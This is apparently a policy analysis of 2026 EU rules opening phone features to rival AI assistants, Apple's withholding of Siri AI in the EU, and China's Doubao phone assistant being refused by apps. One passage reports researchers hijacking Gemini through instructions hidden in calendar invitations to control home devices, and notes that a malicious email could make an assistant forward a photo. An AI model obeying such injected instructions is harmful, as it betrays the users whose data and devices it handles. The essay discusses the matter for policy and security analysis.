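ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from a US technology policy think tank, argues that the Commission designated Android as an operating system and is now using that designation to promote competition in AI services, a separate market. Most of this objection fails because Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to share the system features that its own services use, whether or not the Commission has designated those services. The objection is stronger for Gmail and Calendar, which are separate apps and not part of Android. The Commission seems to have noticed this, because it now describes access to them as something Google provides through operating-system channels.

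Daring Fireball raises the more practical problem that Google could most easily meet the DMA's demand for equal treatment by removing features from Gemini in the EU. If Gemini couldn't operate apps either, Google would have nothing to share. Google has not said that it will do this, and it would be giving up a lot, since about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android. More plausibly, Google may launch some new functions late in the EU, or never, because rivals must get each one when Google's own services do. Europeans would then have more assistants to choose from, but each could do less.

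### The companion order on search data

An assistant also needs information that isn't on the phone, such as whether a restaurant opens on Mondays. The order on search data, which the Commission issued the same day under Article 6(11) of the DMA, may help rival search engines and chatbots provide it. The data include searches, clicks, rankings and what people viewed, according to BTW Media. Google does not have to share its algorithms. It had to finalize the dataset by November 2026 and must set its prices by January 2027, when sharing begins.

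Google has a gatekeeping role here too, since it may assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks before sharing anything. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the Commission can later revise the anonymization method if independent testing supports a change. Rivals may benefit modestly, if Allcott and colleagues' estimate for Bing is a guide, though a newer company with little data of its own could gain more.

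### Google's court challenge

Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul all or part of the Android decision. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26. Google is contesting the search data order as well. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says Android is already open to other services.

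A challenge of this kind doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders it, so the February 2027 deadline for the draft certification terms still stands. In the Android antitrust case, the General Court ruled four years after the Commission's fine, and at that pace all the deadlines would pass before a judgment. By then, Google would have built the access and rivals would be using it, so winning in court would be less useful to Google.

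The Commission published the 32 pages of measures in July. It had not yet published its full reasoning when the Wolters Kluwer commentator wrote a week later, but it has promised to release a version without confidential material. That version should explain why the Commission treated assistants differently from headphones. The court will probably have to examine that difference if Google argues that the safeguards are too weak.

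### What Google and phone makers can keep

Under the order, Gemini can stay on every Android phone and remain the default assistant. Phone makers can still preinstall apps, choose a new phone's defaults, and sell those positions, so Google's contract with Samsung to preinstall Gemini is unaffected. The order does not require a screen that asks people which assistant they want. Rivals also depend on other developers letting assistants use their apps, which some developers resist.

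The US remedies and the EU order therefore address different parts of the problem. Mehta restricted the conditions that Google can attach when it pays for placement, but did little about the features Google reserves for its own software. The Commission has opened those features to rivals but did not address placement. A European who buys a Galaxy phone in late 2027 may find that the button opens Gemini because Google paid for it, and may never learn that a rival assistant could do the same things.

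Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, sees Google repeating what it did in search, with reserved features partly serving the purpose that payments served there. She fears that the market could tip quickly toward one company, because an assistant with more users learns more from them, and she would rather prevent a monopoly now than try to undo one in ten years. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, claims that without such orders Gemini and Siri would be the only mobile assistants, but many people already use ChatGPT as an ordinary app.

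The comparison with search is a good warning, but rivals start from a better position this time because many people already know and like ChatGPT. The main obstacles for these users are that it lacks a wake word and access to their calendar, and the order removes both. The order does much less for an unknown assistant, whose makers still have to find users, pass certification and pay for their servers.

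This also makes Scott Morton's hopes for European innovation look optimistic. She notes that US companies receive 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%, and she expects the order to draw founders and investors to Europe. But an assistant gets the same access to European phones wherever its maker is based. Large American companies that already have an assistant people want are best placed to use that access in August 2027.

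## Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI from iPhones in the EU

Google put Gemini on Android phones in the EU, and the Commission then ordered it to open the features Gemini uses to rival assistants. Apple has the same duty under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), but it has kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU, so there are no Siri AI features there for rivals to request access to.

### What EU users lack and why the Mac is exempt

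Apple announced the restriction on 8 June 2026, the same day it presented Siri AI. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), iPhone and iPad owners in the 27 member states do not get the assistant, the app for returning to old conversations, the built-in writing help or the Siri mode in the camera. They keep the old Siri. The UK and Switzerland are not on Apple's list of affected countries.

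EU users can have Siri AI on a Mac or on Apple's Vision Pro headset. The DMA applies only to services that the Commission has designated, and the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists four for Apple: the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. The Mac and Vision Pro run other operating systems, where Apple can give its own assistant whatever access it likes. The Apple Watch's software isn't on the list either, but Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, so EU watch owners go without too. (The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) wrongly reported that they would get it.)

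If Tom lived in Vienna, he could ask Siri AI on a recent Mac which restaurant Maya had recommended, but he couldn't ask it on his iPhone on the way to the restaurant.

The restriction also affects developers. Apple said in June that developers in the EU could not test or use the new Siri features for their iPhone apps. *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a post on a Mac developer's blog, quotes Simon Støvring, a developer in the EU, who complained that it was hard to judge an app idea without knowing whether Siri AI already did the same thing. In December Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, said European developers were building Siri AI into their apps for customers outside the EU, so Apple may have relaxed this rule.

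### Apple's argument

Apple's case has four steps:

1. As soon as Siri AI is available on EU iPhones, the DMA requires Apple to give any other assistant the same access.
2. With that access, an assistant could read and send messages, open files, buy things and act in any app, and the user could not see or control everything it did.
3. Attackers can hijack AI systems. Security researchers have shown that a hijacked system can steal passwords and photos, or change files and account settings, without the user's consent.
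4. Rivals should therefore reach the phone's data only through an intermediary that Apple calls the Trusted System Agent. Apple would launch Siri AI at once and roll out the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission rejected this plan, and Apple says that leaves it no safe way to launch. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told reporters that the Commission was asking for "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users.

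Even if the first three steps are right and unrestricted access for rivals would therefore be dangerous, it doesn't follow that Siri AI should be the only assistant with deep access to the iPhone for the first year and a half, which was the part the Commission refused.

### The Commission's reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, responded the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", because nothing in the DMA stops a company from introducing a product. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of looking for a compliant solution. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), he compared granting the exemption, which he said the Commission could not do, to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit. During those months, he said, other assistants would not have had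 an equal chance with iPhone owners against Siri AI, which he noted was "powered by Google".

The Commission later wrote on its questions and answers page that Apple must give other companies features equivalent to those its own products use, "subject to user consent", and that an exemption would be against the law and might entrench Apple in a new market. The DMA allows exemptions only on narrow grounds such as public health and public security.

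The Washington Post's editorial board called the Commission's claim that it had not blocked Siri AI "technically true and wholly beside the point", as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2026). Every product rule sets conditions on a launch, but a condition that a company can't safely meet works much like a ban, so whether this one amounts to a ban depends on whether Apple could have met it safely.

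### Access for any assistant, from the first day

Apple is right that it would have to give rivals access to new functions from the first day. The Android order requires Google to give rivals each new function at the same time as its own services get it, and the Commission has not indicated that it reads the law differently for iOS.

Apple's warning about "any" assistant reading messages and acting in apps was reasonable in June but is much weaker now. Five weeks after Apple's statement, the Commission's Android decision let Google limit that access to certified assistants. Wolters Kluwer described the decision as markedly more flexible than the April draft.

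That decision doesn't bind Apple, but the Commission would find it hard to refuse Apple a safeguard that it gave Google. Part of Apple's worry remains, because Google says Android users must be able to bypass certification and give even an uncertified assistant this access. But a bypass that the phone's owner has to choose is quite different from direct access for everyone.

Apple's concern about control is also reasonable, since consent at setup doesn't let a person follow what an assistant does afterwards. Someone might allow an assistant to read and send messages in March and not know in June what it has sent. Apple could address this by requiring every assistant, including Siri AI, to ask before it sends a message or spends money.

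Apple's best complaint about fairness is that the time it wanted before giving rivals full access was not very different from what Google got by launching first. If Apple had launched Siri AI on 14 September 2026 and finished the intermediary 18 months later, rivals would have had full access by mid-March 2028. Google has until August 2027 to open most Android features and until August 2028 to open the last one, and Gemini keeps its advantages on EU phones in the meantime.

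Google's dates, however, are binding, with milestones that outsiders can check, whereas Apple offered a plan for software it had not built. Google is also not exempt from DMA fines while it does the work, and these can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Apple could take the same risk by launching Siri AI and arguing about the details afterwards, but it has chosen not to.

### Whether hijacking is a reason to keep rivals out

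Hidden instructions can hijack an assistant. In 2025 security researchers took control of Gemini with text hidden in calendar invitations and made it operate the lights and shutters in a home. Nobody has a complete defense against such attacks.

Siri AI is also exposed to malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. It searches a person's private messages, reads web pages written by strangers and acts in apps, where it could do harm. Cory Birdsong, quoted in *No Siri AI in EU*, asks how Apple can call such a system private or secure. That overstates the point, because Apple's Private Cloud Compute does protect requests from people who might read them on a server. But it doesn't protect against a malicious email that tells the assistant to forward a photo.

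Apple could reply that it can defend Siri AI better than a start-up can defend its own product, and patch it faster. That is probably true of many small rivals, but less obviously of OpenAI or Anthropic, and it is a reason to test assistants rather than exclude them. A serious flaw in Siri AI could also affect more people. It could reach everyone who accepted Apple's prompt to turn it on, while a flaw in a small assistant would affect only the people who had chosen to install it.

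The Mac also complicates Apple's position. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, a relatively unrestricted system that already runs other companies' AI tools. Apple does not have to open Siri AI's features to rivals there, so the launch does not contradict its decision on iPhones. A phone also goes everywhere with its owner and probably belongs to someone with less technical knowledge. But Mac users have decided for decades which software to trust with their files, and Apple hasn't suggested that this is too dangerous to continue.

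iPhone apps, too, can already access a good deal of personal data. *No Siri AI in EU* points out that a mail app, which may include AI, can log in to its user's mail server directly, which gives it more power than searching the emails stored on the phone. The main exception is iMessage, Apple's own messaging service. Apple's limits therefore often make access slower and harder without preventing it. The extra effort protects some people, since a scammer has to talk them through more steps, but it also makes any rival to Siri worse to use.

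### What the Trusted System Agent would have done

Apple has published very little about the Trusted System Agent. The Financial Times, as quoted by Gruber (2026) on the blog Daring Fireball, described it as a layer of software between the data on a device and another company's AI model. Rivals could use personal information without full access to it. Apple says rivals would have had "the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that the proposal protected privacy by limiting the data that assistants could reach. Both accounts can be true only if the same limits apply to Siri AI.

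Suppose Tom asks ChatGPT on his iPhone where Maya told him to eat. ChatGPT passes the request to Apple's agent, which searches Tom's messages. The important question is what the agent sends back to ChatGPT.

If the phone's index returned the matching messages to ChatGPT, ChatGPT's model would read them and write the answer. Siri AI works in much the same way, so this could be a fair arrangement if searches for rivals were as fast and complete as searches for Siri, though Maya's texts would reach OpenAI.

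If the agent returned only the word "Olmo", Maya's texts would stay private, but Apple's model would have done all the work of finding the answer. Kyle Howells, a developer, raises this objection using a similar request, to find the place where a friend suggested going swimming. He argues that an assistant that can't see the messages has to rely on whatever model Apple supplies to interpret them. A company with a better model than Apple's could then never show it on the tasks where personal data matters most, and ChatGPT would add little to Siri beyond a different voice.

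Apple's public statements don't make clear which of these it had in mind. A simple test of equal access is whether Siri AI also has to use the agent. If it does, Apple has a strong reason to make the agent quick and reliable. The blog post compares the agent with BrowserEngineKit, the toolkit Apple built so that other companies could run their own browser engines on EU iPhones, and argues that little can be expected from a layer that Apple's own products don't depend on.

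A later account, trend's *KI-Siri* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, adds a condition to Apple's proposal that other companies' models could carry out a user's requests but could not keep any data. I think this is the strongest part of Apple's case, because it would protect people like Maya, who have no say in which assistants Tom uses. It is also separate from the argument about hijacking, since an honest company with excellent security might still keep her messages for years.

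The condition would have to be written carefully to be fair. If ChatGPT had to forget everything it learned from Tom's phone, he couldn't return to yesterday's conversation about restaurants, though he could with Siri. A rule that companies may store such data only for the user, and never for training, would protect Maya almost as well.

### Build first or approve first

Apple first proposed the technical fix to the Commission in November 2025, according to the Financial Times, but by July 2026 it had not built the agent and wanted assurances before starting. A Commission official told the newspaper that there had been limited contact about the idea, that Apple had given no details beyond the general concept, and that it had "focused on obtaining a green light to delay the compliance".

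According to Gruber, who gives Apple's side, Apple sent a team with engineers to Brussels to ask whether the agent would comply if Apple built it. The Commission replied, in effect, that Apple should build it first and wait for competitors' comments. He says Apple did not want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone and then learn that it didn't comply. Gruber believes Apple about how detailed the proposal was, partly because Apple spoke on the record and the official didn't. That is a weak reason, because the Commission has also said on the record, through Regnier in June and on its own website, that Apple produced no concrete proposal that would comply.

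Apple's wish for an answer in advance is understandable, although it doesn't give app developers one. As several developers pointed out, they have to build an app and submit it to find out whether the App Store will accept it. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper can formally ask the Commission whether measures it intends to take would be effective, though the Commission can decline to start that process. None of the accounts of the talks mentions such a request from Apple. It would have been a natural step for a company that wanted certainty, and a public refusal would have embarrassed the Commission.

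Apple's conduct makes the 18-month promise harder to trust. Apple said in June that it would keep working to bring the features to the EU, but Joswiak told the French site Numerama that no Apple engineers were working on a way to open Siri AI to competitors. According to The Next Web, the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open software, reported in March that Apple had received 56 formal interoperability requests under the DMA and had not developed a new solution for any of them. Some of those requests may have been unreasonable, but this is a poor record for a company asking for more time.

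In September 2025, two months before it proposed the agent, Apple had also told the Commission that the EU should repeal the DMA (Apple, 2025). Its offer to comply could still have been honest, but the Commission had reason to keep in mind that Apple would gain if the law became unpopular.

### From June to December 2026

Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, spoke by video on 30 June. Both sides called the talk constructive, but neither said what they had agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, inferred that they had agreed very little. People familiar with the call told the Financial Times that the two had discussed how Apple could launch Siri AI without being fined. By then officials had received hundreds of emails from consumers who blamed Brussels, and one spokesperson had received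 death threats.

The Android decision of 16 July probably made an agreement harder. Gruber couldn't imagine Apple accepting similar terms for iOS, such as letting rival assistants run in the background without restriction. In August Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, cited the Commission's question-and-answer page, where the Commission still blamed Apple but promised to keep discussing a "safe and compliant solution".

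Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September without Siri AI for the EU. Three weeks later the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that EU users would wait about five more months at best, until March 2027. He also suspected that Apple was holding the assistant back partly so that unhappy customers would put pressure on the Commission. Van Genabith (2026) calls this extortion in the headline of *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, but attributes the assessment to Gurman in the text and notes that Apple hasn't confirmed any such strategy.

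Apple announced the delay loudly and blamed the law, which fits Gurman's suspicion that it wanted to put pressure on regulators. But a company that sincerely thought the law dangerous would probably have done the same. Apple's handling of the agent is better evidence of its motives, because a company worried mainly about safety would have kept building it.

Apple's earlier delay of Apple Intelligence in the EU was shorter. It launched the first features in the US in October 2024, kept them off EU iPhones because of uncertainty about the DMA, and released them there in April 2025. It has withheld other features for longer. Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* lists iPhone screen mirroring on a Mac, live translation through AirPods and some location features in Maps among the features Apple has postponed in the EU because of the law.

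The gap widened on 13 November, when Apple began selling HomeView, a display for controlling the home. Apple hasn't released HomeView in the EU, and trend's report of 8 December attributes this to the Siri dispute. In the same report, Ternus, who had succeeded Cook in September, said at the opening of an Apple center for developers in Berlin that Apple was working to make Siri AI available to everyone in a way that preserved privacy and security. Apple gave no date. It still described the talks as constructive and argued that the Commission wanted iPhones completely open to other companies' assistants.

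### Japan's side button rule

Japan's smartphone competition law, which took full effect in December 2025, also requires Apple and Google to share features of their operating systems with other companies. They can restrict access for reasons such as security and privacy if no less restrictive measure would work. Under the law, Apple already lets people in Japan assign the iPhone's side button to a rival assistant such as ChatGPT.

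Japan's option to open another company's assistant with a button press covers much less than the EU demands. The other app still can't search messages and photos as Siri AI can, so a user in Tokyo could reach ChatGPT faster but would still have to tell it what a friend's message said. Apple did not withhold Siri AI from Japan, presumably because the law there doesn't require Apple to give other assistants that access.

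Japan is therefore weak evidence that Apple would accept the EU's terms, but good evidence that it could already let iPhone owners in the EU choose which assistant the button opens, without a Trusted System Agent. Apple's security argument concerns private data and control over apps. The button would only open an app the owner installed, as tapping its icon does, which exposes neither. Apple offers this choice only in Japan, most likely because it prefers people to start with Siri.

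The option would not be enough to let Apple launch Siri AI in the EU, because rivals would still lack access to messages and apps. But the Commission describes the duty as covering Apple's own products, "including Siri". The old Siri on EU iPhones responds to the side button and a wake word that rivals can't use, so Apple may owe them some access even if it never launches Siri AI.

### What the delay costs EU users and what it spares them

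The most direct effect of Apple's decision is that many people in the EU go without a better assistant they would have used. Some of them bought an expensive phone partly for its AI features. Most of the roughly 450 million EU residents mentioned by The Next Web would not have had Siri AI anyway, because they use Android or an older iPhone.

Pixel Envy doubts that many Europeans will find the delay upsetting, given how long Apple took to deliver the new Siri anywhere. Hundreds of angry emails to the Commission show that some do, though people who don't mind rarely write. Markeviciute (2026), writing for Euronews, asks what measurable benefits consumers and founders have received in return. On the iPhone, they have received almost none so far. Apple doesn't share features it doesn't launch, so neither Siri nor ChatGPT can search the messages on an EU iPhone.

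The delay spares iPhone users in the EU from testing a beta assistant that strangers might hijack. When Maya texts Tom in Vienna, his iPhone doesn't send her words to a server so that Siri AI can answer a question. The delay also keeps people from getting used to Siri AI while its rivals lack the same access, which was the Commission's main reason for refusing the 18 months. Evidence on search defaults supports that reason, since many people who had used Bing for only two weeks kept using it.

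This benefit depends on Apple eventually launching Siri AI in the EU. If it arrives in 2027 with real access for rivals, EU users will have waited some months for a choice that Americans don't have. If Apple never launches it, they will have lost the assistant without gaining any competition on the iPhone.

Apple can wait to release Siri AI in the EU because it can go on selling iPhones there without it. Europe brought in nearly 27% of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year, according to Reuters, but Apple publishes no separate figure for the EU. Losing customers there would hurt Apple, and EU buyers who want a deeply integrated assistant can already get one on Android, where Gemini has the access that Apple says is too dangerous to share. Nobody has published figures showing that many iPhone owners have switched for this reason.

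## Assistants that operate other companies' apps

Apple and Google have argued with the European Commission about which assistants may act inside a phone's apps. App makers have a separate worry. A delivery company may not care whether Gemini or ChatGPT orders dinner through its app, but it may care a great deal that the customer never looked at the app.

### Two ways into an app

Structured integration, where an assistant calls functions that the app's developer has offered, runs through App Functions on Android and App Intents on the iPhone. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a to-do app with a function for creating a task, and the process goes like this:

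1. The developer marks the functions that assistants may use and describes each one in plain language.
2. Google's tools put these descriptions in a file, which Android uses to build an index.
3. The assistant, which needs a special permission, looks in the index for a function that fits the user's request.
4. It fills in the details, such as the title, time and place of a reminder. The app then creates the task and returns the result to the assistant.

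Nothing happens unless the developer has done the first step, and even then the user may never see the app. McCullough (2026) explains in *The Intelligent OS* that people with Samsung's Galaxy S26 can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat from Samsung Gallery, and the photos appear inside Gemini. In May 2026 Google was still testing the link between Gemini and App Functions with a limited number of apps.

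Screen automation, which Android provides through Computer Control, needs no help from the developer. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" of App Functions, whereas with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control". (An OEM is a phone maker.) When an assistant first tries to use an app this way, Android shows a permission dialog, according to Google's *Android Computer Control*. The European Commission likewise describes structured integration as covering tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, and screen automation as depending on the user's consent.

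Structured integration should work better than screen automation when it is available, because an assistant that calls a named function doesn't have to find buttons on a screen. A writer at Android Authority kept wanting to point out the menu button to an AI agent, and took back control because it spent so long on simple steps. But few companies had functions ready in early 2026, so McCullough presents screen automation as a way for developers to reach users with "zero code". This benefits only companies that want assistants in their apps.

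### Ordering dinner by hand and through an assistant

Suppose Tom wants Thai food delivered by seven. The table compares what happens when he orders it himself and when an assistant orders it for him.

| Stage | Tom uses the app | Assistant calls the app's functions | Assistant works the app's screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the app | He sees promotions and sponsored restaurants | The home page never appears | The home page loads in a window he isn't watching |
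| Choosing a restaurant | He scrolls through the company's ranking | The company decides what to return, and the assistant decides what to tell him | The assistant reads the ranking and can ignore it |
| Choosing dishes | He sees suggested extras and discounts | He hears about them only if the function includes them and the assistant passes them on | The assistant can skip them |
| Paying | He uses the company's checkout page | The assistant may ask him to confirm in its own app | Gemini alerts him before a purchase |
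| Afterwards | The company knows what he looked at and rejected | The company knows what he ordered | The company has a record of taps that Tom didn't make |

The delivery company keeps more control when it writes the functions itself. It can put its discounts in the data it returns, require certain details or leave out anything it doesn't want assistants to do. With screen automation, the company's advertising may still load, but a restaurant could be paying for a top placement that no customer sees.

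A hypothetical delivery company earns $6 in commission on an average order, plus $1.50 from sponsored listings and extras. If half its orders move to assistants and those bring in only the commission, its revenue per 100 orders falls from $750 to $675. It would need about 13 extra orders through assistants to make up the $75. That seems possible, since ordering by voice is easier and people may do it more often. A company that earned nearly all its money from advertising couldn't make up the loss with extra orders.

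The larger risk is to the delivery company's brand. Tom might name the company the first time he orders, but once he is used to asking the assistant, he may just say "order Thai food", and the assistant will choose both the company and the restaurant. Delivery companies would then have to compete to be chosen, perhaps by paying for it, as Google has paid browser and phone makers to be the default search engine.

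### The Doubao phone

The first big public test of screen automation took place in China. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes an AI model and chatbot called Doubao. On 1 December 2025 the phone maker ZTE began selling the Nubia M153, with the Doubao phone assistant built into its operating system. The phone sold out at once. It cost 3,499 yuan (about $500) and was available only to developers and industry professionals, according to Li and Lv (2025), in *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*.

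Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) describes ByteDance's demonstration video, in which its Doubao assistant compared prices across shopping apps and booked a restaurant. Doubao could work in the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo, the review and lifestyle apps Dianping and Xiaohongshu, and the travel app Trip.com, none of which belongs to ByteDance. A user could ask for a milk tea, and Doubao would open a delivery app, search, pick a shop and fill in the order, leaving the user only to confirm the payment.

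Within two days, some users were logged out of WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, with a warning about an abnormal login environment. Two large state banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, showed pop-ups telling customers to disable the assistant before continuing, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Taobao and the payment app Alipay also restricted users. WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the phone had probably triggered its existing security controls.

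That explanation is plausible. Fraudsters and game cheats also use software that imitates taps, so an app that looks for imitation taps will catch a helpful assistant too. But it doesn't explain why the companies behind the apps kept the assistant out once they knew what it was.

ByteDance gave way quickly. On 3 December it removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, and on 5 December it restricted what the assistant could do in finance apps, games and apps that pay small rewards for activity. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives, but a person familiar with the matter denied it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025).

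### A protocol for refusing

ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant on 14 September 2026, and the first phone with it, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, went on sale two days later. The assistant could now also search the phone's photos, text messages and notes, and run tasks at a set time or place, such as turning on the air conditioning when the owner got home. *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that ByteDance admitted that using AI to operate a phone still needed work, including on reliability.

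The new version came with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets an app's developer state what assistants may do in the app. A developer can forbid everything, or only certain pages or actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content. Before each action, the phone checks which assistant is making the request, what the developer has declared and what the user has authorized. The operating system enforces the limits, so they don't depend only on the assistant following them, and the phone keeps a record for later checks. *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), from the Ningbo news site 中国宁波网, describes these steps.

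For the first 30 days, Doubao could operate other companies' apps only if their developers had agreed. When a reporter for the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 tried the new phone on its first day, Doubao couldn't post, order food or shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao (*豆包手机二代”落地*, 2026). After the 30 days, ByteDance would gradually let Doubao operate every app whose developer had not refused, after assessing how risky each one was.

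By the end of 14 October, when the notice period closed, 155 apps had refused. Counts published that day range from 151 to 155 because ByteDance was still updating the list. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 and the Alibaba group for 23, together 57% of the list. The video company Kuaishou had 14 and the food delivery company Meituan had 11. The rest included Pinduoduo, the ride-hailing company Didi, several banks and the three national telecom companies. Doubao can't operate any of these apps, though the phone's owner can still use them by hand.

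SAEP is a clear improvement on December 2025, when apps could object only by blocking the phone. But a developer who doesn't object before the notice period ends is taken to have agreed. Doubao would therefore operate the app of a small developer who had never heard of SAEP, much as Google uses a website's pages in AI Overviews unless the owner opts out. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026) reports that developers can refuse at any time and that ByteDance says it will respond within three working days.

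The protocol doesn't stop apps from blocking the phone itself. From 24 September, Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* logged out NaviX Ultra owners, and some received short bans for using a "third-party" tool. ByteDance said the assistant had done nothing in the game. Reporters later found that the problem occurred even with screen automation switched off, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese technology site 极客公园. The cause remains unconfirmed, but people lost access to the game because of the phone they had bought, including some who had never asked Doubao to play it.

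### Security reasons and commercial reasons

ByteDance's list does not give the companies' reasons. 吕 (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, discusses likely reasons by type of app. Messaging apps hold private conversations. Shops have to settle who is liable when an assistant buys the wrong thing. Banks have strict identity rules, and competitive games have to keep out automated play.

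The best evidence for these concerns comes from banks. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, writes that banks could not tell the assistant's actions from the customer's, which makes fraud harder to detect. One user posted a video showing their bank balance on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. The balance had apparently left the phone through the assistant. Banks can do little about this, even if their own apps are well protected.

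The commercial reasons are also strong. At a forum in Beijing shortly after the launch, Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Taobao makes money when people browse and sellers pay to be noticed. If someone asks Doubao to find the best-value phone, Taobao might still make the sale, but it no longer decides what the buyer sees first.

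Security concerns can't easily explain all the refusals. DeepSeek and Kimi, chatbots that compete directly with Doubao, also refused, although they hold no bank accounts and run no shops. People do tell them private things, however. A company worried only about payments could have used SAEP to block its checkout page and leave its search page open. But a blanket refusal is quicker to write, and a company that distrusts ByteDance might not rely on it to follow more detailed limits, so the blanket refusals are only moderate evidence of a commercial motive.

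极客公园 suggests that apps which depend on keeping people inside them tended to refuse, while those that mainly want completed orders tended not to. JD.com, which sells many goods itself and is not on the list of apps that refused, fits this pattern. Didi doesn't fit it well, because it earns its money from completed rides and still refused. The video services iQiyi and Bilibili don't fit well either, because they depend on viewers' time and had not refused. They may have had less to fear, since people still have to watch the videos themselves.

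Meituan and Didi refused Doubao but were willing to let WeChat's AI take orders for them. In June 2026 WeChat invited developers to let its AI use their services. The first testers included JD.com, Meituan, Didi and Trip.com's Chinese parent brand, according to 符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀*, a post on a finance blog. One explanation is that Meituan and Didi prefer to work with Tencent. Another is that WeChat's program gives them control that screen automation takes away, because developers authorize the AI and write functions for it. If Meituan offered Doubao the same functions, that would favor the second explanation.

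As early as 2017, Tencent reported Huawei to regulators over an Honor phone that suggested restaurants based on the owner's WeChat conversations, according to Caixin Global. The European Commission now wants rival assistants on Android to be able to offer almost the same feature.

### How Google started with Gemini

In February 2026 Google launched a much narrower version, called screen automation, as a test on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones in the US and South Korea. Gemini could operate only a "curated selection" of apps for food delivery, groceries and rides. The selection excluded messaging and banking apps, where Doubao had met some of its strongest resistance. Users could watch the task in a live view or take over at any point.

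In May Google announced that Gemini would soon handle more tasks, such as booking a spin class or filling a grocery cart from a list in a notes app. In Brooks's example, a user photographs a travel brochure, asks Gemini to find a similar tour for six people on Expedia, and gives the final confirmation. Companies seldom name a partner in their advertising without asking, so Expedia probably didn't object, though the example doesn't show what the two companies agreed. McCullough says Google was working with a small set of app developers. Neither announcement mentions fees paid by Google or by the app companies.

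Google's restraint and its size both make a public fight less likely. The M153 was a limited run from a phone maker with a tiny market share, so WeChat lost almost nothing by keeping the phone's owners out. ByteDance had also approached larger phone makers, but most declined to give Doubao such deep access. A delivery company that blocked Gemini would annoy people with the newest Samsung and Google phones, and customers who asked Gemini for Thai food might get it from a competitor that allowed Gemini. Accepting Gemini on those terms wouldn't show that delivery companies like them. Websites that stayed in AI Overviews after Google offered an opt-out were in a similar position.

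If a company does nothing, the result depends on the system. With App Intents or App Functions, its app offers the assistant no actions. With Doubao, its app stayed closed to the assistant for 30 days and has been due to open since. With Computer Control, Google or the phone maker can add its app to the list without the company's help.

### Which services the assistant chooses

On the day the NaviX Ultra went on sale, Doubao couldn't order from Meituan or Taobao, but it had permission to use ByteDance's own apps, and the phone came with a feature called Doubao Shopping. This is weak evidence that ByteDance deliberately steered buyers, because ByteDance's own rules barred Doubao from most other apps that month. Whatever ByteDance intended, someone who asks the phone to buy a kettle and doesn't feel like opening Taobao is more likely to end up in ByteDance's shop.

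The refusals may therefore help ByteDance, the rival they were meant to hold off, because each shopping app that shuts Doubao out leaves ByteDance's own shop with less competition among people who buy through the assistant. Taobao loses few sales this way while few people own the phone, but it would lose many more if such phones became common.

An assistant can also steer users by choosing which products to show them. In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, a user photographs a new home and asks for a cabinet that suits its style and is no wider than 1.2 meters, and Doubao suggests three that cost less than 1,000 yuan. The user can't tell whether Doubao left out a better one, and 智东西's account doesn't say which shops Doubao searched or how it chose the three.

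Google's curated list raises the same problem at an earlier stage. If Gemini can operate one delivery app and not another, it will send orders to the first, even if it isn't designed to favor either. The experiments on search defaults suggest that this advantage lasts. People are probably less aware of which delivery company an assistant chose than of which search engine they are using, because the food arrives either way. However, they notice a higher price or a cold meal more readily than slightly worse search results.

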